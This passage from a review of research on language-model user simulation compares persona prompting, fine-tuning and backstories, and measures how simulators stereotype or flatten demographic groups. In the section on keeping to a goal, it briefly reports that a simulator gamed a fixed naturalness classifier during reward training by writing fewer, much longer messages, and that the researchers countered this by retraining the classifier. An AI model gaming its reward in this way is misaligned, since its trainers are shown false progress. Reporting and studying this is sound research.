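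A model's similarity score can also fall because it imitates the speaker better, as can the matching scores used to test HumanLM. Suppose Marta is equally likely to give any of $n$ replies with unrelated meanings. A perfect imitator picks one at random and matches her actual reply $1/n$ of the time, so its average similarity is $1/n$. A bland reply that touches equally on all $n$ has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each. With four possible replies, the perfect imitator scores 0.25 and the bland reply 0.5. A model that stops writing bland replies may therefore score lower while becoming more like Marta.

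### What the five set-ups leave out

Each set-up adds to the previous one, so fine-tuning is tested only together with a persona, examples and retrieved material. The experiment cannot show how well fine-tuning works alone, or whether it makes the examples unnecessary.

The researchers also probably fine-tuned one model for all users. The paper describes the fine-tuning as adapting a model to "the user's specific writing patterns", but says they trained on the full training set. Each Bluesky "user" is a cluster of similar accounts, grouped by the people who compiled that dataset, so a good imitation of one copies a type of person rather than an individual.

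The instruction to write one sentence may also have made the simulated replies easier to detect. Word count was an important clue on Bluesky and Reddit, and a classifier can easily identify one-sentence replies as simulated if real users often write more.

A second study on X, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026), fills part of the gap. It fine-tuned models on pooled data from 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others. It also varied the prompt, both with and without fine-tuning. The prompt could include a history of up to 29 earlier messages with the user's replies, and a biography that a larger model had written from those replies.

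The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in English, before and after fine-tuning. A length ratio of 1 means simulated replies were as long as real ones. Distance in meaning is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Length ratio | Shared words (ROUGE-1, 0 to 1) | Distance in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 4.42 / 1.00 | 0.079 / 0.207 | 0.615 / 0.418 |
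| Biography | 4.91 / 0.94 | 0.084 / 0.220 | 0.513 / 0.407 |
| History | 1.12 / 1.09 | 0.182 / 0.229 | 0.428 / 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 / 0.96 | 0.190 / 0.229 | 0.420 / 0.397 |

Without fine-tuning, the history was far more useful than the biography. A model with a history wrote replies of about the right length that were closer to the real reply in wording and meaning, while a model with only a biography wrote replies almost five times too long.

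Fine-tuning made that choice much less important. A fine-tuned model given no information about the user came about as close in meaning to the real reply as an ordinary model given both the history and the biography (a distance of 0.418 against 0.420). Adding both to the fine-tuned model reduced the distance only to 0.397. Fine-tuning without any information about the person therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the total improvement from 0.615 to 0.397. Most of that probably came from learning how people on X reply.

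The small gain from a user's history that remains after fine-tuning is better evidence that the model used something about the individual. Before fine-tuning, the history also provides examples of what a reply on X looks like, and someone else's history might do that almost as well. Schwager and colleagues recommend generic examples when a user's own are unavailable, but they did not test them. After fine-tuning, the model has learned the format, so any benefit from the history is more likely to come from the user's habits and opinions.

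In one test, the real user replied "LOL" to a news item saying that July had been the hottest month on record. The ordinary model generated "By a landslide in the land of make believe", and the fine-tuned one generated "LOL the Moon???". Fine-tuning could also make a reply worse. When someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied "Story of my life", while the fine-tuned model generated "You should be grateful you have a job."

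In English, fine-tuning improved wording, length and meaning together, which is further evidence against a general trade-off between form and content. The results were worse in other languages. In German, wording improved but distance in meaning hardly changed. In Luxembourgish, replies became closer to the right length, but their distance in meaning from the real reply grew for all three models tested, from 0.579 to 0.605 for Llama. The models are less proficient in Luxembourgish, which may be the reason, but the Luxembourgish comments also came from a moderated news site instead of X.

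### Why did fine-tuning help with officials but not here?

Merrill and Srivastava found that fine-tuning roughly doubled how often simulated officials passed as the right speaker, even when the prompt already included a description and examples. Pagan and colleagues, whose study differed in several ways, added fine-tuning to a similar kind of prompt and got mixed results.

| Study | Speakers | Model size | Trained on | What it measured | Effect of fine-tuning |
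|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava | 21 officials and judges | 70 to 120 billion | Each speaker separately, as the paper implies | Likeness to the speaker | Clear gain |
| Lee and colleagues | Ten young adults | Not stated | Each speaker separately | Match with the real message | Gain in style, hardly any in content |
| Schwager and colleagues | 650 English-language X users | 8 billion | 3,800 other users together | Match with the real reply | Gain in wording, length and meaning |
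| Pagan and colleagues | 742 users and 59 clusters | 4 to 70 billion | Apparently all users together | Whether the text looks human | Mixed, often worse for base models |

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning worked on Schwager's 8-billion-parameter models, and the one large model in the mixed study did not stand out.

Training on everyone together doesn't explain the result either, though it could blur the differences between users. Schwager's models and the simulators of Wang and colleagues also learned from many users, and both improved. Those models were given people's histories during training, so they could learn how to use them. The description of Pagan's method suggests that the researchers fine-tuned on replies first and added the persona, examples and retrieved posts to the prompt afterwards. If so, the fine-tuned models hadn't been trained on that kind of prompt.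 The officials' models did better without examples in the prompt, which fits this explanation. Nobody tried removing the examples for the social media users.

The officials' speech also gave the models more to learn from. Their turns averaged between 49 and 110 tokens, and the classifiers saw only turns of more than ten or twenty words. A one-sentence post on X shows little of a person's habits. This difference in length may explain a smaller benefit from fine-tuning on X posts, but not why fine-tuning made some base models easier to detect.

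The starting model probably explains that part. Fine-tuning on human replies removes an assistant model's writing patterns, and a base model has few of these. Base models already wrote the least detectable replies in this study and the most human-like ones in Kang and colleagues' tests. Brief training on a narrow set of posts may then add its own regularities, such as a slightly wrong average word length.

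The most important difference between the studies is probably the measure. A classifier trained to recognise Marta's writing may accept "slugs again. every year" as hers even if the simulator never makes typing errors. A classifier trained to separate people from machines would detect the missing errors, but it wouldn't test whether the post sounded like Marta or her neighbour. Fine-tuning could improve the first score and leave the second unchanged or worse. This is an inference, because the officials' study did not train a classifier to detect machine text and the social media study did not train one to recognise each user.

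Researchers could answer much of the question by training separate and shared adapters for the same Reddit users, then testing each with and without examples in the prompt. They would have to score how closely the replies resemble both the user's writing and human writing in general.

### Keeping to a goal

A simulated customer also has to pursue a goal over several messages. Marta might want to save her lettuces for less than ten pounds and without poison, because she has a dog. If the simulator never mentions the dog, the chatbot may recommend poison and look worse than it is.

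Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, compared simulators on 2,000 tasks taken from real chatbot conversations. They divided each task into one to seven pieces of information and had a model check how many the simulated user conveyed. A conversation passed the human-likeness test if at least one of three detectors classified the user's messages as human. A *valid* conversation had to pass this test, convey at least 80% of the task, end properly and avoid basic faults such as copying out the task description.

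| Simulator | Share of the task conveyed | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna, prompted | 85.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b, fine-tuned | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| SFTUser-14B, fine-tuned | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0, with rewards | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

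Prompted assistants kept to the task but rarely sounded human, while older fine-tuned simulators sounded more human but left out over a third of the task. The only prompted models tested were assistants playing a role. The test did not include prompts containing a real user's messages, or base models without fine-tuning.

Prompted assistants also revealed too much too soon, as they did in Kang and colleagues' travel conversations. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro conveyed 70% to 77% of the task in their first message, compared with 56% for real users. GPT-5.6-Sol was also wordier than real users, with a median of 83 words for each piece of information compared with their 34. UserLM-8b instead revealed too little, and 31% of its messages contained nothing relevant to the task, compared with 7% for real users.

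UserLM-2.0 is the researchers' own simulator. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on users' messages, then trained it further with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

The quality term is 0 if the conversation contains a basic fault, which makes the whole reward 0, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier classifies the user's messages as real and 0 if it doesn't. Termination adds 0.2 for ending after everything has come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending too early. A natural conversation that conveys four of five points and ends too early earns 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. An unnatural one that conveys all five and then ends earns 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

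The naturalness classifier has to be updated during training, because the simulator learned within 75 steps to get the full naturalness reward from a fixed classifier by writing fewer, much longer messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Using a fixed classifier or a language model as judge was worse than using no naturalness reward. Without one, 42% of conversations passed as human, compared with 11% with the fixed classifier and 14% or 25% with a language model as judge.

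Reward training seems to have made UserLM-2.0 keep to its task better but sound less like the users it learned from, although the paper describes the model as losing no naturalness. Separate detectors trained for each simulator gave the final model's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reward training. A detector trained on all the simulators also became harder to fool. Only Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rated the final model as more human.

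Long tasks remain difficult for the models. When the task had one piece of information, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid. With seven pieces, only 13% were, compared with 82% for real users. GPT-5.6-Luna conveyed 78% of these longest tasks but produced no valid conversations.

Improving the prompt can sometimes achieve a goal better than fine-tuning. In Merrill and Srivastava's simulated meetings, prompted speakers attempted 14% of the votes on the agenda, while fine-tuned speakers attempted 39%. The prompted speakers attempted 47% when the agenda included times and they had to state the time before each turn.

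### Which simulator trains a better assistant?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) propose judging a simulator by how well an assistant trained with it serves real people. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges and rewards, and changed only the simulator. All the simulators in the main comparison were based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

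One simulator was told only to play a user with a certain goal. Another began with a real user's opening message, and a third was given a persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth, SFTUser, was trained on real users' messages in WildChat.

In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. They saw answers from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose one each time. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so the training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained with SFTUser won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

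People did not test the assistants trained with the two better role-playing simulators, so the evidence on those comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations with a checklist for each answer. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of checklist items. Training with the three role-playing simulators raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with SFTUser raised it to 61.5%. Better prompting closed about half the gap between basic role-play and fine-tuning. WildBench conversations come from the same source as SFTUser's training data, which may favour SFTUser, although the assistant trained with it also did better in the human test.

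The benefit was largest for creative writing, role-playing and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. An assistant can often solve a maths problem without knowing much about the user, but it has to find out what kind of story the user wants.

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced significantly better assistants, but larger role-playing simulators did not. The assistants satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger fine-tuned model learns real users' behaviour more accurately, whereas a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user.

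An assistant can also do well with the simulator it was trained with but worse with another, so testing with only the first can hide a weakness. When tested with the basic role-play simulator, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100 and the assistant trained with SFTUser scored 88.7. When SFTUser played the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5 respectively.

SFTUser left out 39% of the task in Gul and colleagues' comparison and produced valid conversations only 14% of the time. A simulator like this could make an assistant fail a test unfairly, but training an assistant with SFTUser worked better than training with a simulator that was too cooperative. Gul and colleagues did not train an assistant with UserLM-2.0, so it is unclear whether a simulator that keeps more closely to the task would work even better for training.

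## Which methods stereotype the speaker's demographic group?

A simulator can stereotype a group by exaggerating how it differs from others. Simulated women in their fifties might mention grandchildren far more often than real ones do. A simulator can also erase differences within the group, so that all the simulated women sound alike. A model can have one fault without the other, so each needs its own metric.

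A person's demographic group is a poor guide to how they talk. In sociolinguistics, as Konnelly and colleagues explain, a persona is a social type that speakers create through repeated choices of language. They cite a study of a queer speaker who took on a "gay diva" persona among close friends, partly by speaking in falsetto. The falsetto was part of that persona and did not result from belonging to a group.

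### Finding the words that mark a group

Linguists call a form *marked* if it has something the default form lacks, such as the "-s" in English plurals. The idea also applies to people, since American texts usually mention someone's race only if the person isn't White. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) uses this idea to measure stereotypes without a prepared list of them.

1. Ask a model for many self-descriptions from each group, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."
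2. Choose a default for each characteristic. Cheng and colleagues use White people for race and men for gender.
3. For each word, compare its odds in the group's texts with its odds in the default's texts, and divide the difference by its uncertainty to get a $z$-score.
4. Keep the words with a $z$ above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word has to pass against both White people and men.

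If a word occurs $y_1$ times in the group's texts and $y_2$ times in the default's, the score is

$$z = \frac{\ln\dfrac{y_1+a}{N_1-y_1-a} - \ln\dfrac{y_2+a}{N_2-y_2-a}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_1+a}+\dfrac{1}{y_2+a}}}$$

Here $a$ is the word's count in the rest of the collection. $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the lengths of the two sets of texts, each plus the length of the rest of the collection. Adding $a$ keeps a rare word from looking important by chance.

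Suppose a simulator writes 10,000 words each as older women, younger people and men, with youth and maleness as the defaults. Each word below also occurs 10 times in another 10,000 words.

| Word | Older women | Younger people | Men | $z$ against younger people | $z$ against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grandchildren | 30 | 2 | 10 | 3.66 | 2.53 |
| knees | 30 | 2 | 26 | 3.66 | 0.46 |
| tomatoes | 30 | 28 | 27 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

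For "grandchildren" against men, the adjusted counts are 40 and 20. The difference in log odds is about 0.69 and its uncertainty is about 0.27. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.53 before rounding. The word passes both tests, so it marks older women. "Knees" marks older people in general, and "tomatoes" doesn't mark any group.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to 2,700 self-descriptions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. The marked words included "resilience" for Black women, "petite" and "delicate" for Asian women, and "religious" for Middle Eastern people. For White people, they were mostly plain descriptions such as "blue" and "freckles". None of the top words was negative in tone, so a check for insults would not have flagged them.

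Using a fixed list of stereotypes was also misleading. GPT-3.5's White personas contained more words from a list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did, because the model described White men as "tall" and "athletic" too. Still, by such lists, both models' Black and White personas were more stereotyped than the ones people wrote from the same prompts.

Some marked words are not stereotypes. Cheng and colleagues' lists include "she" and "african", for example, and real older women may well mention grandchildren more than men do. The method compares simulated groups with one another, so only a comparison with real speech can show whether a difference is exaggerated.

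### Labels, names and interviews

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, used marked words to compare ways of writing a persona prompt. Their prompts assigned the role with "You are...", "Think of..." or a short interview. In the interview, an interviewer asks about gender or race, an interviewee answers, and the model continues as the interviewee. The prompts indicated the group with a plain label ("a Hispanic woman"), a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

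This gave nine types of prompt, each tried with 15 demographic groups and five instruction-tuned models. For every combination of group, prompt type and wording, each model wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media bios.

In all five models, names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in self-descriptions. They also mostly made the descriptions more varied in meaning, although this pattern was not clear in Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. Self-descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more marked words and less variety than those by other personas.

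Names and interviews also reduced the differences between groups. The table shows the standard deviation between groups in the number of marked words. The figures are estimates for self-descriptions, calculated from Lutz and colleagues' regression.

| Model | "You are" and a label | "You are" and a name | Interview with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
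| OLMo-2-32B | 12.7 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.7 | 13.3 | 14.7 |

Some models also switched languages when they played Hispanic people, although every prompt was in English. When the prompt used "Think of" with a plain label, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English, but none when the prompt put the same label in an interview. Llama-3.1-8B still switched languages in 12.6% of cases with the interview format.

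Fewer marked words don't necessarily mean a better imitation. Lutz and colleagues assumed that self-descriptions should not differ by race or gender alone, and did not compare the model's self-descriptions with those of real people. By their measure, a model that ignored the persona would score perfectly. Names may help partly because they give the model less information. For example, when a prompt used "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname associated with Black Americans, the model described him as a history enthusiast from Paris.

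A survey test supports this suspicion about names. Lutz and colleagues compared the models' answers to 100 opinion questions with those of real Americans. They used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move between answer options, and how far, to turn one set of answers into the other. For OLMo-2-7B, the best model, the distance was 0.14 with "You are" and a label. Using a name instead left it at 0.14, while an interview that stated labels lowered it to 0.12, a closer match to real people.

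Larger models were not better. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B matched real opinions worse than random answers would have. In 88% of cases, the Llama model assigned more than 99.9% probability to a single answer, though members of any real group disagree.

### Text about a group and text by its members

A demographic label can also make a model speak as outsiders imagine the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that web text seldom records its author's identity. The phrase "a blind person" often comes from sighted people writing about blind people. A model prompted with the phrase may therefore draw on that writing instead of what blind people write.

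The researchers compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as members of their own group, and others answered while imitating a group they did not belong to. The researchers then used six measures for each model to check which set of human answers its answers resembled more.

When asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, models playing a White person gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a nonbinary person. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The resemblance to outsiders' imitations disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as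 judging whether a message was offensive.

The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups on nearly every measure. In a hundred answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Making GPT-4's word choice more random did not solve this, because the model began to write nonsense before its answers varied as much in meaning as people's.

All four models had been trained to follow instructions, which is a likelier cause of the flattening than the one Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give. They blame training that rewards likely text, but this explanation is weak because the loss in that training is lowest when a model reproduces the whole range of human answers in the right proportions. In the doctoral thesis on base models, Kang similarly argues that many reported failures of simulation come from telling an assistant to play a user.

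The argument that a demographic label makes a model draw on outsiders' writing about a group is harder to dismiss, because it also applies to base models. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of real Black participants, though differences remained. Researchers who only want variety may not need demographic labels, because personas made of random facts, such as a pet's name and a favourite meal, usually produced the widest range of answers.

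### Adding what the person has written

Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, measured exaggeration against real individuals. They gave 124 Americans a two-hour, 141-question survey, in which some questions asked them to write about their lives and work. For every pair of participants, they calculated the similarity of their demographics and of their answers. The correlation between the two, $r_{\text{human}}$, was 0.132, so demographic similarity explained less than 2% of the variation in how similar people's answers were.

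They then simulated each participant, calculated the same correlation for the simulated answers, and expressed the excess as

$$\text{Bias} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{AI}} - r_{\text{human}}}{r_{\text{human}}}$$

A positive score means that demographically similar people answer too much alike. The table gives results for GPT-4o.

| What GPT-4o received about the person | Bias | Correlation with the person's own answers |
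|---|---|---|
| Demographics | +101% | 0.62 |
| Demographics and personality traits | +76% | 0.66 |
| Demographics and written accounts | +8% | 0.64 |
| All of these, and social habits | −6% | 0.67 |
| Traits and written accounts, without demographics | −56% | 0.66 |

When the prompt gave only demographics, GPT-4o gave them twice the influence they really have. Adding people's own accounts removed nearly all of the excess, even with the demographic labels still in the prompt. Adding personality scores removed only a quarter of it. Leaving out the labels overcorrected, making similar people less alike than they really are. The exaggeration therefore came from giving the model labels without other information about the person.

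Results vary between groups, which the average does not show. Among the 18 Asian participants, demographic similarity was essentially uncorrelated with how alike their real answers were (−0.004). In simulations from demographics alone, the correlation rose to 0.216, and with the fullest profiles it was still 0.095. These figures are rough because the group is so small.

This is the closest evidence that a person's own words reduce stereotyping. But the accounts were replies to questions about identity, not ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o used them to answer a survey. The score also measures only how much the differences between groups were exaggerated, not how varied the answers were within each group.

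### Starting with an individual instead of a group

A researcher can also create an individual first and find out the demographics afterwards. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) prompted base models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 backstories. One narrator recalls a mother who spent the narrator's allowance on roses, and some breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk.

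Most backstories don't state every demographic fact. Moon and colleagues therefore had the model answer a demographic questionnaire as each narrator, several times over, which gave probabilities instead of fixed labels. To build a sample that resembled the respondents to a real survey, they scored how well simulated person $j$ fits respondent $i$ with

$$w_{ij} = \prod_{l} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

where $t_{il}$ is the respondent's value for trait $l$, and $P(d_{jl}=t_{il})$ is the probability that the simulated person has that value.

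Suppose the survey's respondents are Marta, a woman over 50, and Jo, a woman under 50. Narrator A is a woman with probability 0.9 and over 50 with probability 0.6. For narrator B, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8.

| | Narrator A | Narrator B |
|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Jo | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

*Greedy* matching gives each respondent the narrator who fits them best, so Marta and Jo both get A. *One-to-one* matching uses each narrator once and maximises the total score. Giving A to Marta and B to Jo scores 0.64, while the reverse scores 0.76, so Marta gets B although A fits her better. With a larger pool of narrators, fewer people get a poor match.

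After matching, Moon and colleagues still added the respondent's demographic labels to the backstory before asking the survey questions. Under greedy matching, narrator A would therefore be described as over 50 when standing in for Marta and under 50 when standing in for Jo.

The experiments tested two base models on three Pew Research Center opinion surveys (waves 34, 92 and 99). The figures are average Wasserstein distances from the real answers.

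| Method | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|
| Short biography listing traits | 0.254, 0.348, 0.296 | 0.260, 0.359, 0.237 |
| Traits as questions and answers | 0.238, 0.371, 0.327 | 0.347, 0.429, 0.395 |
| Backstory written to fit given demographics | 0.244, 0.419, 0.302 | 0.236, 0.378, 0.215 |
| Backstory first, greedy matching | 0.227, 0.313, 0.288 | 0.247, 0.392, 0.320 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.057, 0.091, 0.081 | 0.057, 0.091, 0.081 |

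With Llama, writing the backstory first matched the human answers most closely on all three surveys, but it improved on the best older method by only 3% to 10%. With Mixtral, backstories written to fit given demographics did better on all three. The abstract's "up to 18%" corresponds to the improvement of greedy matching over random matching, not over ordinary persona prompts. All the methods were much further from the human answers than two halves of the human sample were from each other.

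### Answering as a member would

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) call a simulation *deep* if it answers as a real member of the group would, and *shallow* if it answers as an outsider expects a member to. American political parties make a good test because their supporters see themselves very differently from how their opponents see them.

Their base models wrote longer backstories by answering a series of questions from an oral history project. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained stray text, such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 interviews averaging 2,500 tokens.

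One test measured the gap between the two parties' ratings of the same party on traits such as morality and intelligence. The table gives the study's figures for Democrats: the gap, the spread of the answers, and Cohen's $d$, which is the gap divided by the spread.

| Respondents | Gap | Cohen's $d$ | Implied spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-Small, traits as questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
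| Mistral-Small, interview backstories | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, interview backstories | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning from expert summaries of a backstory | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

Labels almost removed the gap between the parties here rather than exaggerating it, and backstories restored much of the gap. GPT-4o produced a realistic gap, but its simulated partisans varied less than half as much as real ones, which a researcher who checked only the gap would have missed. The base models' answers varied more than people's.

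In another test, participants guessed how the other party had rated each side, and real people overestimated how extreme those ratings were. For Republicans, the size of this effect in humans was 1.18. When personas listed traits as questions and answers, the two models erred in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-72B produced 4.50, a large exaggeration, and Llama-3.1-70B produced −0.77, which reverses the effect. With backstories, they produced 1.06 and 1.01, much closer to the human result.

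As the average backstory grew from about 600 to 2,100 words, the simulated answers came closer to the human ones. Rejecting inconsistent interviews cut the distance between simulated and human answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* extended the method from opinions to decisions about money. In a *dictator game*, one player decides how to split a sum with another. In a *trust game*, one player sends money, which is tripled, and the recipient decides how much to return. The simulated players were also given the year of the original experiment, and a filter removed implausible answers.

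In one dictator game, real Democrats gave members of their own party $0.66 more than members of the other party, and real Republicans gave $0.65 more. With traits written as questions and answers in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's simulated Democrats were far too partisan (a gap of $1.66) and its Republicans not partisan enough ($0.26). With backstories, the gaps were $0.72 and $0.73. Across eight such figures for each of three models, backstories came closer to the human result than all three label-based prompts in 21 of 24 cases.

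A model invented all these backstories. *Synthia*, by Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, instead uses language models to build narratives from real people's Bluesky posts, and reports a closer match with human opinions on several surveys. Basing the narrative on real posts brings the method nearer to simulating a particular speaker, although a model still writes it.

### Do short dialogue samples avoid stereotyping?

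Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend short samples of dialogue partly because role-play prompts produce stereotypes, though they did not measure stereotyping. Their reasoning is plausible because Marta's posts contain no label that could lead the model to draw on other people's writing about women her age. The posts also rule out many speakers who share her demographics but not her manner.

The support from backstories is indirect. Backstories can run to several thousand words, while the Team Fortress player's sample was three messages. Longer backstories worked better, so their success is weak evidence of what three messages can do. The backstory studies also measured survey answers and behavior in games, and they matched simulated people to groups rather than to real individuals.

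None of the studies described so far measured stereotyping in a model that had read, or trained on, one person's dialogue. In the closest study, *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) sorted real social media users into 25 clusters and trained an adapter on each, partly to avoid stereotyped personas. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut a classifier's accuracy at spotting simulated threads from 99.99% to 95.3%, and agents began with more varied opinions. But the study did not test for stereotypes, and each adapter models a type of user rather than an individual.

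A direct test would compare simulated replies with real ones from speakers in several groups. The model would simulate each speaker from a demographic label, from a sample of their dialogue, and after fine-tuning on their dialogue. Researchers could then count the marked words in the real replies and in each simulated set. If the simulated replies had more marked words than the real ones, that would be exaggeration. If they varied less among members of a group, that would be flattening. Giving the model a sample from another member of the same group would show whether it had learned anything about the individual beyond their group's traits.

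### Guessing the group from the words

A model can infer a speaker's demographic group even when no label is given. Moon and colleagues' matching depends on such inferences, because they used models to answer demographic questions about narrators who had not always stated the answers. In Marta's posts, dialect, spelling and topic could all be clues.

Suppose 30% of a forum's members are over 55, and the model assigns an 80% probability that Marta is one of them, based on her writing style. In its training text, people over 55 mention grandchildren in 10% of posts and others in 1%. Without her posts, the model would mention grandchildren in 3.7% of the posts it generates for her. With them, it would do so in 8.2%, compared with 10% if the prompt stated her age. Leaving her age out of the prompt therefore does little to prevent the stereotype, which may not fit the real Marta, since she may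 have no children.

This guess can be accurate for the group as a whole. If the training text reflects real life, the model will mention grandchildren about as often as people who write like Marta do. The guess becomes a stereotype when the training text exaggerates, as outsiders' descriptions of a group may. A longer sample replaces guesses with facts, but only on the subjects it covers.

### Who is in the training text

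A base model's mixture of speakers also contains more of some kinds of people than others. In Moon and colleagues' test on one survey, the distance between Llama-3-70B with backstories and real respondents was 0.200 for those aged 18 to 49, 0.242 for those aged 50 to 64 and 0.303 for those 65 and over. The distance was 0.233 for White respondents and 0.311 for the other racial groups together. Human samples vary too, but by much less. Kang, Moon and colleagues likewise found that simulations of Republicans were usually less accurate than those of Democrats.

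Some people are barely represented in the training data. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give the examples of cultures that rely on speech more than writing, and the 37% of the world's population who, by the figure they cite, had never used the internet.

Choosing backstories in the right proportions gives each demographic group its correct share of the sample but doesn't improve how well the model imitates the group's members. Moon and colleagues found that smaller groups still got poorer matches because there were fewer narrators to choose from. They suggest generating extra backstories for these groups.

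Assistant training also biases models toward playing people with few faults or hardships, so many real people have no counterpart among their personas. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects* calls this the "Lake Wobegon effect", after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Base models are less prone to it, though they still reflect the imbalances of the web.

Fine-tuning can replace those imbalances with narrower ones. The *REALTALK* models were trained only on dialogue from young Americans, and the public-meeting models only on speech from judges and officials. A shared simulator trained on chatbot logs may give a newcomer like Marta the habits of chatbot users.

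An adapter trained only on Marta's archive avoids that problem. But the original weights stay frozen, so the model keeps whatever associations it has with people who write like her. If someone asks the simulated Marta about a subject that never came up on the forum, such as her family, the model may answer from those associations.

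## Do different simulated people stay different from one another?

A model that fills gaps this way for Marta will probably do the same for other terse gardeners, so the simulated gardeners will be more alike than the real ones. A model can therefore imitate one person convincingly without producing a varied group.

Replies to the same message can differ between people, and one person can also reply in several ways. Suppose two simulators each write two replies to the post about slugs as Marta and two as Jo, another member.

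| | Marta, run 1 | Marta, run 2 | Jo, run 1 | Jo, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | "copper tape. waste of money" | "Dig a pond! Frogs eat slugs." | "Dig a pond! Frogs eat slugs." | "copper tape. waste of money" |
| Simulator B | "copper tape. waste of money" | "copper tape. waste of money" | "Dig a pond! Frogs eat slugs." | "Dig a pond! Frogs eat slugs." |

Simulator A varies what each woman says but doesn't distinguish between the women. Simulator B distinguishes between them but gives each only one thing to say. If the two different replies have unrelated meanings, the Vendi score for all four replies together is 2 for both simulators, so it doesn't reflect this difference. The score for each woman separately is 2 for A and 1 for B. Kang and colleagues' comparison of base models and assistants used eight replies in one context, so it did not test whether different speakers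 stayed different.

The *intra-class correlation* (ICC) does separate the two kinds of variety. A researcher collects $k$ texts from each simulated person, measures a feature such as word count, and calculates

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{MS_{\text{between}} + (k-1)\,MS_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $MS_{\text{between}}$ grows as the people's averages move apart, and $MS_{\text{within}}$ grows as each person's own texts vary more. The ICC is 1 for simulator B and 0 or lower for simulator A. The ICC for real people falls between these values.

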